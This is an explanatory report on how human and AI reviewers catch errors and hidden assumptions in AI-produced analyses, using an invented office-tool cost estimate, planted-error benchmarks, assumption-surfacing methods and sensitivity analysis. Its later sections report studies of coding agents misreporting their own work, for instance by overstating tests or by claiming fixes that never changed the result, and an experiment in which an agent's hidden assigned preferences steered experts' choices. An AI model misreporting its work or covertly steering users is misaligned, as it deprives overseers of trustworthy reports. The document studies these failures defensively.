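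A newer model would not remove every difference, because the studies also used different kinds of errors. Queen and colleagues planted contradictions between a paper and its record. Many of the errors in the 2024 studies were in the code, such as a badly merged dataset or a wrongly defined variable. A paper can accurately describe the output of faulty code. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know what the code should have done, and can't learn that by comparing documents.

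The people working without AI also had more room to improve in one study than in the other. In the DiscoveryAgent study, they worked alone for an hour on a paper from which the researchers had removed the easy errors. They found almost nothing, so nearly any useful help would have raised their score. The teams in the 2024 trial worked together for seven hours and had the original data, so their results were harder to improve on.

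Their motivation may have mattered too. The 2024 participants became co-authors regardless of how well they performed, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on ChatGPT to save effort. People who let ChatGPT read the code for them may stop looking for errors that only a careful reader would notice.

The DiscoveryAgent study is better evidence about current tools, and it reasonably supports using an AI reviewer to check whether a report matches its run record. The 2024 trial is larger and involved real errors, so it is far better evidence about people, but it can't show that today's AI systems would have the same effect on major errors. Neither study measured whether readers notice something missing from both the analysis and its record.

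### Experts who adopt the AI's choices

The reviewers in both studies checked work that someone else had finished. Many people instead direct an AI analyst themselves and approve its choices along the way. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), the experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, tested how independent that approval is. Participants followed the agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

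Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it. They worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The analysis required four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure success as harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could compare farms using difference-in-differences or by adjusting their levels of output (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

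Participants did not know that the agent's preferences were random. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed.

Such choices can decide the outcome. Suppose the programme raises harvests by 5% and operating costs by 4%. Harvest per hectare rises by 5%, but harvest per dollar rises by only about 1%. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of roughly 3–4%, so the programme meets that target only when harvests are measured per hectare.

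In the experiment, the agent's randomly assigned positions on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent also argued for a randomly assigned final recommendation, but that had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. This suggests the agent shaped the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices, although the 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis.

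When the researchers asked the participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Both options were defensible and the agent may have persuaded participants with good reasons, so following it was not a mistake. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent may also have improved the work in other ways. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. That comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of analysts may have differed in other respects. If the finding is confirmed, an AI agent can remove many plain errors while leaving analytic choices less examined.

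In the Chinese report, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected participants from the agent's influence. Expertise seemed to help more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. The two findings are compatible because experts who check whether work is valid can catch a flawed method, but that check gives them no reason to reject a defensible option or ask who chose it.

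### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured how often readers notice an unstated premise in a long estimate, and their results for other kinds of error don't reliably predict this. Omissions may be harder to detect because there is no figure on the page to question, or easier because readers may not need the code or the run record to notice them. A manager who has spent a month correcting an AI tool's drafts might see at once that the office-tool estimate allows no time for checking, while a statistician who has never used such a tool might verify every formula and miss the omission.

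A direct test could use two versions of the same long report, one that leaves out the checking time and one that includes a realistic allowance for it. Reviewers would succeed if they named the missing factor in the first version and recognised that it could reverse the recommendation. Complaints about checking time in the second version would count as false alarms. The researchers would also have to limit each reviewer to a few objections, perhaps three, because a reviewer who listed fifty omissions would probably include the right one without knowing that it mattered.

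## Do AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI and human reviewers tend to comment on different things. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared the comments of three AI systems with the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. On an average paper, people and AI commented on about 7 of the same paragraphs. The AI systems raised about 15 further points that no person did, mostly about technical details and whether the evidence supported a claim. People raised about 9 that no AI system did, such as objections to a paper's scope or motivation.

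AI reviewers raise points that people miss, although Nguyen and colleagues did not check how many of these points were right. The points that only people raised may matter more for finding hidden assumptions. For example, someone who complains that the office-tool estimate leaves out checking time is objecting to the scope of the analysis.

### One hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors concerned statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far the results generalise. The AI models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. For example, Litvak deleted a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs and the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main outcome.

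Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026. The best of the eleven systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For one of the seven, Litvak had deleted a paper's details of pre-registration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

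This weakness matters here because a hidden assumption is usually left unstated. The office-tool report has no line for checking time, just as the altered psychology paper had no line about unreported measures. The office-tool omission could be harder to notice, because a reviewer can learn from psychology's reporting conventions what a paper should contain, but there is no similar convention for including checking time in a report on a software purchase.

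Seven errors are too few to show how often AI reviewers miss omissions in general. Litvak also checked by hand only some of the planted errors and scoring, and did not have human reviewers review the same papers.

### How an AI reviewer overlooks a gap

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced why one type of AI reviewer overlooks omissions. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, they describe ARGUS, a system they built to check studies that use difference-in-differences against 11 requirements. One requirement is that the compared groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. For each requirement, ARGUS searches the study for relevant passages, and a language model then judges whether the evidence in them is adequate.

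To test ARGUS, researchers planted 33 flaws, one at a time, in a short invented study. They made 22 by rewriting a passage to describe a faulty design, and 11 by deleting the evidence for a requirement. ARGUS caught 89% of the rewritten passages but only 45% of the deletions. Every time it missed a deletion, its search had found nothing relevant, so it returned "unknown" without consulting the language model. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model the empty section directly, it flagged all 11 deletions.

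On real papers, an "unknown" from ARGUS often reflects a failed search rather than a gap in the paper. In a pilot with five published papers, ARGUS returned "unknown" for 22 of 55 assessments, but two human annotators had both found evidence for 19 of those 22.

Asking an AI reviewer about one assumption at a time may help. When GPT-4o had the whole study, it found 29 of the 33 flaws with a separate question for each of the 11 requirements, and 24 with one question covering them all. That difference could be chance, and GPT-4o is an old model. ARGUS also checks only the requirements on its list, so it would not catch a missing allowance for checking time unless someone had written that requirement down.

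### Scores depend on the errors and the instructions

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, late 2025) tested five models on 713 pairs, each a machine-learning paper and an inserted error that invalidates one of its main claims. The models had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its first ten guesses in 39.1% of cases and among its first three in 19.2%.

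Newer models have scored much higher on similar tests, although the papers and errors were different. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, a system that used GPT-5.5 to read papers passage by passage found 71.6% of the planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 357 errors planted in 30 papers. The highest scores were 71% on astrophysics papers and 81% on machine-learning papers. These errors included wrong equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations, but the benchmark did not cover missing controls or inadequate experiments, where many hidden assumptions would be.

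The prompt made a large difference. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for a referee report without further guidance, it found 37% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With a 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error, it found 53%, but the share of false alarms among its comments on unaltered papers rose from 1% to 19%. A prompt of almost 6,000 words found no more errors than the 471-word prompt, but it cut false alarms to 5%.

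Making a check compulsory also helped. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was allowed to download the papers a study cited but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. Anyone who wants an AI reviewer to compare a report with its sources should therefore check that it opened them.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how well models judge an analytic choice. The researchers took the designs of published machine-learning experiments and made a second version of each with one flaw in the method, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder version. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model scored only if it was right both times, so guessing would give 25%. The best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 78–79%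 on 1,858 pairs. The researchers had removed many easy pairs, and they estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid, so the scores may underestimate the models' ability.

When the models chose wrongly, they often praised the flawed design for being specific, stating its procedure openly or following common practice. One model preferred a design that leaked information into the experiment because the text disclosed the leak. An AI-written estimate can easily have all these qualities. The office-tool report gives exact inputs, shows its multiplication and values time at an hourly wage, as many business cases do. A reviewer of that report also has no sounder version to compare it with.

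### Spreadsheets and economic models

Fewer studies have tested AI reviewers on quantitative models. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 language models, all now out of date, a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. Each found between 2 and 12 of them. The stronger models were good at spotting wrong formula references, but results were less consistent for omissions, such as a profit formula that left out fixed costs. A harder task had four logic errors in formulas for classifying triangles, and most models noticed one or none.

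*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 100 debugging tasks on financial workbooks that average 21 sheets. The instructions don't specify the type or location of the error. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected about half of the cells that needed changing and completely repaired 12% of the workbooks. Repair is a stricter test than detection, because one error can affect hundreds of cells and a workbook with even one wrong cell counts as a failure.

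Newer models still overlook evidence in workbooks. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, asked models questions about complete files, and the best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave a fully correct answer in 38.3% of attempts. In one failed attempt, a model asked to list certain tenancies left out three that qualified only because of a break clause on a separate sheet. An AI reviewer that overlooks such a sheet can't tell that an analyst has ignored it.

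A language model can also check whether a calculation responds correctly when its inputs change. In *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, presented in November 2025, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to automate 13 such checks. The checks came from a list used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the UK's health service. Software changed the inputs of a model comparing asthma treatments, and o4-mini judged whether the results responded as they should. When the software set patients' quality of life to zero, for instance, the asthma model correctly returned zero quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life.

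The asthma model passed 12 of the 13 checks, and the exception came from a lookup table that the user had not fully updated. NICE had already approved the model and nobody had planted errors in it, so the trial shows that AI can run these checks, but not how many faults the checks would find. The office-tool estimate would pass such checks. The tool's value falls to zero if the minutes saved do, and doubles if the hourly wage doubles. But nobody can vary the checking time, because the calculation has no input for it.

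### What false alarms cost

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors and made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. Some could be, since the original papers probably had faults of their own.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an AI checker finds mistakes in research papers. GPT-5 lists the mistakes in a paper, and a second pass removes those that look like false alarms. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The people who confirmed the flagged mistakes had developed the checker, so they may have judged its results generously. They had also told it to ignore experimental design choices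 and report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas. Precision could be much lower for objections to assumptions, which are harder to settle.

If an AI reviewer flags 30 possible problems in a report and a person needs six minutes to check each one, checking them all takes three hours, no matter how many turn out to be real.

| | 83% precision | 30% precision |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5 | 21 |
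| Real errors | 25 | 9 |
| Checking time per real error | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |

Many real errors don't matter to the conclusion. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, human reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead readers. At that rate, even with 83% precision, 30 flags contain about eight such mistakes. A person checking the flags would take about 22 minutes to find each one, so they would find two or three in an hour.

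An AI reviewer's precision, the share of its comments that are correct, can fall to around 30%. Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers on unaltered papers and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of comments were clearly false. But among the leading systems' comments on mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Among their general comments, such as those about contradictions between sections, 3% were false. AI models and software judged which comments were false, and nobody checked those judgements against a human expert's. Still, the results suggest that precision should be measured separately for each kind of comment.

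Precision also falls when faults are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AI scanner that caught 74% of faulty items and cleared 89% of sound ones, yet only 16% of its alarms were right. If 3 items in 100 are faulty, such a scanner catches about two and wrongly flags about 11 of the other 97. A reviewer who asks an AI system to question every line of a report can also get mostly false alarms if only two or three of the report's assumptions matter.

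A reviewer can get a high detection score by objecting to almost everything. When Zhang and colleagues ran ARGUS with Claude Opus 4.8, it caught all 22 rewritten flaws, but in 18 of the 22 comparisons it also flagged the same requirement in the sound version of the study.

False alarms also bother people who use these tools. Nguyen and colleagues ran a public website that reviewed 1,100 papers, with about 20 comments per review. Users gave 407 comments a positive vote and 283 a negative one. An AI model sorted the negative votes by likely reason and attributed 39% to false alarms and 17% to trivial points. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures don't measure overall precision.

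### Pooling different models

Several models together find more errors than one model alone, because each misses some errors that others catch. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. Running the same model again seems to add much less. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, and the extra runs found no additional errors.

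Like the students who inspected Panko's spreadsheet, AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors as one another. If the eleven systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Instead, all eleven missed seven out of 100 errors. Some errors are evidently hard for every system, and combining evidence helps less when the sources make the same mistakes.

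Pooling also adds to the reviewer's workload. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, over 3,100 more than GPT-5.5 alone, and found 22 more of the planted errors. Many of these comments must be duplicates that software could merge, but merging doesn't remove false alarms. A reviewer with little time could start with the comments that several models made independently, but would then miss the errors that only one model found, which are the reason for pooling.

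A whole group of models can also miss an unclear definition. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for known faults in a set of data-analysis questions. Together they found 83% to 88% of the faults, depending on how much information they had, but none noticed that one question defined "frequency ratio" ambiguously. An AI analyst given that question would have to choose a meaning, and these five reviewers would probably not check which one it chose.

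Pooling does not help with an assumption that the AI analyst shares with all the AI reviewers. Suppose most of the business cases in the models' training data value saved time at the hourly wage and ignore the time spent on checking. One model may then write the office-tool report the same way, and the others may not flag it. Planted errors are a poor test for shared assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues used AI models to write their errors, and they warn that AI reviewers may notice such errors easily. People wrote the original papers, so the benchmark can't show how often AI reviewers overlook an assumption that an AI analyst made on its own. An employee who has used the tool for a month learned about it from experience rather than from the models' training data, and may add more to a group of six AI reviewers than a seventh model would.

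## How can assumptions be brought into the open?

If an AI analyst and its AI reviewers share an assumption, rereading the report is unlikely to reveal it. Military planners and intelligence analysts faced the same problem with human colleagues long before AI. Some of their methods start from the conclusion and work back to what must be true for it to hold.

### Working back from a plan

RAND, a US research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning in the late 1980s and early 1990s to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar describes five steps, which start from a finished plan. The planner first lists the plan's assumptions, then picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. For each of these, the planner then chooses signposts, which are events that warn that the assumption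 is failing; shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold; and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In the office-tool example, one such assumption is that staff will use most of the saved time productively. A signpost could be a survey in which staff report spending more than five minutes checking each task. The organisation could shape the outcome by training staff to recognise which outputs need a full check, and hedge by signing a contract it can leave after a year.

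None of this helps with an assumption that nobody has listed. To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and three RAND colleagues advised in 1993 taking each statement of what the organisation will do and asking what it implies about the world. Statements that reflect a real choice are the most useful. An army that decides to stress attack over defence probably believes something about its future wars, but a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, because no army would plan for the opposite. In the office-tool report, the revealing choice is to multiply minutes saved by an hourly wage, which makes sense only if a saved minute is worth as much as a minute of work.

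A reviewer can't quote an unstated assumption, so they have to argue that it is there. In RAND's approach, the reviewer shows where the plan relies on the assumption, what would go wrong with the plan if the assumption were false, and that nothing in the plan addresses that possibility. That argument works for the missing checking time because the total counts all 12 minutes, a few minutes of checking per task would reverse the result, and the report has no scenario in which staff check anything.

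The RAND team tested the method on a draft of the Army's plans for how it would fight. They read the documents, interviewed the people who had written them, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. The 1993 report gives nine as examples. Of these, only the unstated ones were arguably important by the report's own definition, such as the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective. Nine hand-picked examples can't show that unstated assumptions usually matter more, but someone who reviewed only the stated ones would have missed the assumption about long-range weapons.

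Most of the evidence that the method works comes from the people who developed it. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans assumed that strong economic growth would continue, and the head of planning seemed surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out. The market fell before the company had fully considered that possibility. Nobody can count the surprises that a method prevented, and the 1993 report concedes that following a single plan over time would prove nothing without a competing plan to compare it with.

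Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide, analysts write down their current conclusion, list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for it to be valid, and challenge each one. A second guide with the same title recommends including outsiders in the group and sorting the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. Outsiders help because colleagues who have worked on a question together for months may no longer notice the assumptions they share.

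US intelligence agencies have heavily promoted the check and similar techniques since their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Yet *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors in thinking they target. Experiments on related techniques had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments but had little effect in the other. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred, so a perfunctory challenge can strengthen a group's belief in a false assumption.

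In a small pilot study, Artner and colleagues found that intelligence papers using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. Analysts had chosen which papers to use the techniques for, so the techniques may not have caused the difference. The pilot also provides little evidence about the key assumptions check, because finished papers often don't show whether analysts did one.

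### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down reasons for the failure. The team starts by treating the whole conclusion as wrong, rather than examining the premises one by one as in a key assumptions check. The two techniques often turn up the same problems.

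For the office tool, the team might imagine that a year has passed and the tool has returned $20 million on a cost of $30 million. One member might write that only half the expected users adopted it. Another might write that people finished early and did nothing useful with the time, and a third that people spent their afternoons correcting drafts. The calculation has no line for time spent on corrections. A premortem can find such missing factors because people start by picturing the office rather than reading the formula.

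However, a team doing a premortem is told to explain why the plan failed, so it would list reasons even for an excellent plan. A long list is therefore no evidence that the plan is weak, and the team still has to work out which reasons could reverse the decision. The lack of evidence that Artner and colleagues describe is a reason for caution here too.

### Writing assumptions down and rating them

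An assumptions log keeps the results of these exercises in one place. The Government Analysis Function recommends that a log describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. A separate log does the same for decisions. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, then reviews the analyst's checks and carries out any others that seem necessary.

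A draft UK government template, the *Assumptions and decision log guide*, also has fields for a plausible range, the date of the next review, and the place where the analysis applies the assumption, down to the line of code. Recording the location is especially useful when the analyst is an AI, because a reviewer can then check that the calculation uses the stated value.

An AI analyst may choose a definition or a default that no person has considered, and a blank in the sign-off field would show that nobody has accepted responsibility for it. But a manager who signs off forty rows in five minutes will fill the blanks without considering the choices.

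People can log only the assumptions they have noticed. The template's guidance warns that important assumptions missing from the log can drastically affect the results without anyone realising. The Government Analysis Function says its book has helped change how government assures its analysis, but gives no figures on how many bad assumptions people have found using the logs.

The template includes a rating of each assumption's quality as red, amber or green. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a more detailed system, NUSAP. It records a number's numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, which give the system its name. The spread is the range of error, the assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree describes how the number was produced. Raters typically score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria.

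Suppose the 12 minutes came from a stopwatch trial with 200 volunteers. A rater might give these scores:

| Criterion | 12 minutes saved per task | 0 minutes spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between what the trial measured and what the estimate needs | 1 | 0 |
| Amount of data | 3 | 0 |
| Quality of the method | 2 | 0 |
| Agreement with independent evidence | 1 | 0 |

Volunteers may save more time than other staff, so the figure may be unreliable even if the trial gives a narrow range, such as 11 to 13 minutes, that makes it look reliable. The low score for fit reflects this. A low score means that little supports the number, though the number may still be right.

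The zeros in the last column make it obvious that the estimate is weak, but the column exists only because someone had already noticed the omission. NUSAP is a method for rating the numbers already in an analysis, and it has no step for finding missing ones. The evidence for it, like the evidence for logs, is mostly examples of its use rather than trials that compare analyses done with and without it.

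### Asking the model for its assumptions

A reviewer can ask an AI analyst to list its assumptions. The list takes seconds to produce and can serve as the first draft of an assumptions log. It can also draw on knowledge that the model had but didn't use. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, for example, the newer models often applied a method only when the prompt described the situation.

The list may still leave out the assumptions that matter most. For the office-tool report, a model's list would probably include the 60% adoption rate and the 12 minutes, because they look like assumptions. It is less likely to include the decision to multiply saved minutes by a wage. The model may never have compared that method with another, so there may be no choice to report.

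The list is also new text, written after the analysis, and may not match what the model did. Even the reasoning a model writes out before answering is often unfaithful to the computation behind the answer, according to the summary of earlier research in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents misreport their own work. They sampled 435 reports that agents had given to software developers in real projects and checked the claims in each against the record of the run. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in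 100 of those.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 unfaithful claims from cases where a developer challenged the agent and it admitted a problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved rather than invented something, often after making real changes and running real checks. One agent tested a plug-in in a simulated version of the program it was for, then assured the user that it would start normally. It froze when the user tried it in the real program.

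In another case, an agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the user's screen still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. The same thing could happen in an estimate. If a reviewer asks an AI analyst to allow for checking time, the analyst might add a row to the assumptions sheet and report that the estimate now includes checking time, while the formula for the total still uses all 12 minutes. The reviewer should check whether the total has changed.

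These figures come from programming logs that developers had agreed to publish, so the rate for cost estimates or forecasts could be quite different. Yang and colleagues describe the 37% as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for all such reports. They also left some claims unresolved because the records were incomplete.

An AI reviewer with access to the run record can catch many of these claims, especially if it is told what to look for. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of misreporting they had found. They compared it with the same model given the record and only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

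| | One-sentence request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims found) | 60% | 87% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 79% | 91% |

The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's design made the difference, and FaithDetector's judgements may share errors with the researchers' own labels. Still, a reviewer can copy the approach with little effort by asking, for each claim of success, which result in the record supports it, which version of the work that result came from, and what remains untested.

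Checks like this would not flag the office-tool report, because it describes its calculation accurately. Yang and colleagues warn that scoring a report only on the absence of false claims would reward leaving things out. By the same reasoning, a short, accurate list of assumptions can be less useful than a longer one with a few mistakes.

### Building an answer from visible choices

Ye and colleagues' system has a model set out the choices that lead to different answers, rather than explain an answer it has already given. The user then decides among those choices. The researchers call the result a conceptual multiverse, after a statistical method that reruns an analysis under many combinations of defensible choices.

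Suppose someone asks whether we should fear death. An ordinary chatbot might reply that fear of death isn't useful, which answers a narrower question than the one asked. The system instead first offers a choice of approaches, such as asking what death takes away or starting from the experience of facing it. Each option leads to further choices and finally to an answer. The user can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the choices behind it.

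One AI agent builds this tree, a second checks it and a third repairs the faults, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checking agent runs six tests:

- Each step of the reasoning has a clear result, so that two reasonable people would end up in the same place.
- Each step does what the option shown to the user describes, and nothing more.
- The options differ from one another.
- No option contradicts an earlier choice.
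- No plausible option is missing.
- Each question follows naturally from the one before.

The second test looks for a common kind of hidden assumption. If the step behind the option "count the time saved" also values that time at full wages, a user who chooses the option accepts that valuation without seeing it. To test for missing options, the checking agent tries to come up with a plausible one that isn't listed. After Ye and colleagues adjusted the system with a philosopher, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, the checks agreed with the expert's verdict on 91% of new test cases.

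Fifteen students tried the system, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students first developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored the multiverse and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one reorganised the essay around different readings of the question, and one added open questions. One student said that their prompts to ChatGPT had contained "implicit assumptions".

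A second group wrote guidance on how an AI assistant should answer a controversial request, and two of the five participants changed their ideal answer after using the system. One participant traced a set of bad answers to one flawed assumption and asked to reject, all at once, everything that followed from it. A reviewer of a long report could save time the same way, since one bad definition can affect dozens of figures.

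The study can't show how much of this was due to the system. Everyone used it second, so some of the changes may have come from spending longer on the question. There were few participants, they judged the benefits themselves, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the interface. Some participants found the number of choices overwhelming. The philosophy trees averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers, far more than a manager could explore in an hour.

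None of the tasks was a numerical estimate, but a tree for the office tool might include a decision about what share of the saved time staff put to use, with "all of it" leading to a purchase and "half of it" to a rejection. The greater danger is that the tree omits a whole question. The test for missing options applies only to questions already in the tree, so a missing question about checking time would come to light only if the checking agent produced it as the natural next question. Because the same model builds and checks the tree, it could easily omit the same question twice.

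The multiverse shows which assumptions could lead to which answers, but the reviewer still has to find out which assumptions an AI analyst relied on in a particular report.

### Three prompts for the office-tool report

A reviewer can ask a model, a colleague or themselves a few questions without any special system. Three prompts based on the methods above give different results for the office-tool report.

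The first question is "What would have to be true for this recommendation to be right?" A quick answer repeats the inputs, such as 60% of staff using the tool and saving 12 minutes per task. A more careful answer works back from the cost to show that staff must use 54% of the saved time productively to break even, which exposes the assumption that they use all of it that way. This answer still leaves out checking, and a reviewer who thinks only about idle staff might decide that 54% is easy to reach.

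The question "What was left out?" comes closer to exposing the hidden assumption, particularly if the reviewer asks for every step between opening the tool and sending the finished work. Those steps are writing the request, reading the draft, correcting it and sending it. The report has no figure for reading and correcting, so asking this reveals that checking time is missing.

It will probably also produce a long list of other omissions, such as training and security reviews, and a rough calculation helps to sort them. Eight hours of training for all 10,000 staff would cost $4 million at $50 an hour, well below the $25.2 million surplus. Just one minute of checking per task would cost more than the training, at $4.6 million a year, so checking time is the omission to look into first.

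The third prompt is "What would a critic define differently?" In measuring saved time, the report counts a task as finished when the tool has produced a draft, but a critic might count it as finished only when the document is fit to send. This is another way to find the missing checking time, and it can work even if the list of steps looks complete. The reviewer can then ask whoever ran the trial behind the 12 minutes whether the stopwatch stopped when the draft appeared or when someone had finished correcting it.

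## How can a reviewer tell which assumptions drive the result?

A reviewer who asks what an analysis has left out may find a dozen doubtful assumptions but have time to look into only two. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's result changes when its inputs or structure change, helps the reviewer choose which two. For an estimate as short as the office-tool report, a calculator and a small spreadsheet are enough.

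### One input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others at the report's values and recalculate the total. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example. The last row is the share of saved time still useful after checking, which the report doesn't state but in effect sets at 100%.

| Input | Report's value | Plausible range | Annual value across the range | Break-even |
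|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the tool | 60% | 50–70% | $46.0–64.4 million | 32.6% |
| Minutes saved per task | 12 | 9–15 | $41.4–69.0 million | 6.5 |
| Tasks per user per week | 20 | 15–25 | $41.4–69.0 million | 10.9 |
| Saved time that is useful (unstated) | 100% | 40–100% | $22.1–55.2 million | 54.3% |

The tool costs $30 million, and its value stays at or above $41.4 million when any one of the three stated inputs varies across its range. An AI analyst that tested only those inputs could truthfully write that the tool pays for itself across every range, but changing the unstated share alone reverses the decision.

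The last column comes from threshold analysis, in which the reviewer works out how far an input would have to move before the decision changed. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, calls that point a switching value. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) illustrates both methods with an imaginary project whose benefits exceed its costs by £582,000. Raising equipment costs by 20% cuts that surplus to £507,000, and raising them by 40% cuts it to £432,000. The benefits still exceed the costs in both cases, but these tests don't show how much further equipment costs could rise before the surplus disappeared. On the same figures, they would have to rise by about 155%. The initial investment of £2 million would have to rise by only 29%, to £2,582,000. A 29% overrun is much more plausible than a 155% one, so the investment figure needs closer checking.

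A reviewer can't rank the inputs of the office-tool estimate by their thresholds alone. The estimate multiplies all its inputs together, so any one of them can fall to 54.3% of its reported value before the tool stops paying for itself. The inputs differ in how plausible such a fall is, and only the one in the last row of the table has a break-even value inside its range.

A reviewer who uses a threshold also doesn't have to defend a range. Two people may disagree about whether 40% is a sensible lower limit for useful time, yet agree that a threshold of 54% is uncomfortably close to the assumed value.

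### Several inputs at once

Suppose that half the staff use the tool for 15 tasks a week and that it saves them 9 minutes each time. The tool is then worth $25.9 million, which is less than it costs. Each of those three figures passed the test on its own, but the test was misleading because it changed only one input at a time. If the true values of all three inputs are below the reported ones by the same percentage, the decision reverses at about 18%. If useful time is also lower by the same percentage as the other three, the decision reverses at 14%.

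The chance of such a combination depends on whether the errors are connected. Suppose every value in each range is equally likely. If the three stated inputs vary independently, the chance that the tool is worth less than $30 million is about 0.3%. If they always rise and fall together, it is about 9%. They could move together if, for example, all three figures came from the same group of enthusiastic volunteers. A reviewer should therefore ask where the inputs came from before dismissing the worst case as too unlikely to matter.

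Adding the unstated share has a much larger effect. If all four factors vary independently and every value in the 40–100% range is equally likely, the chance of a loss is about 29%.

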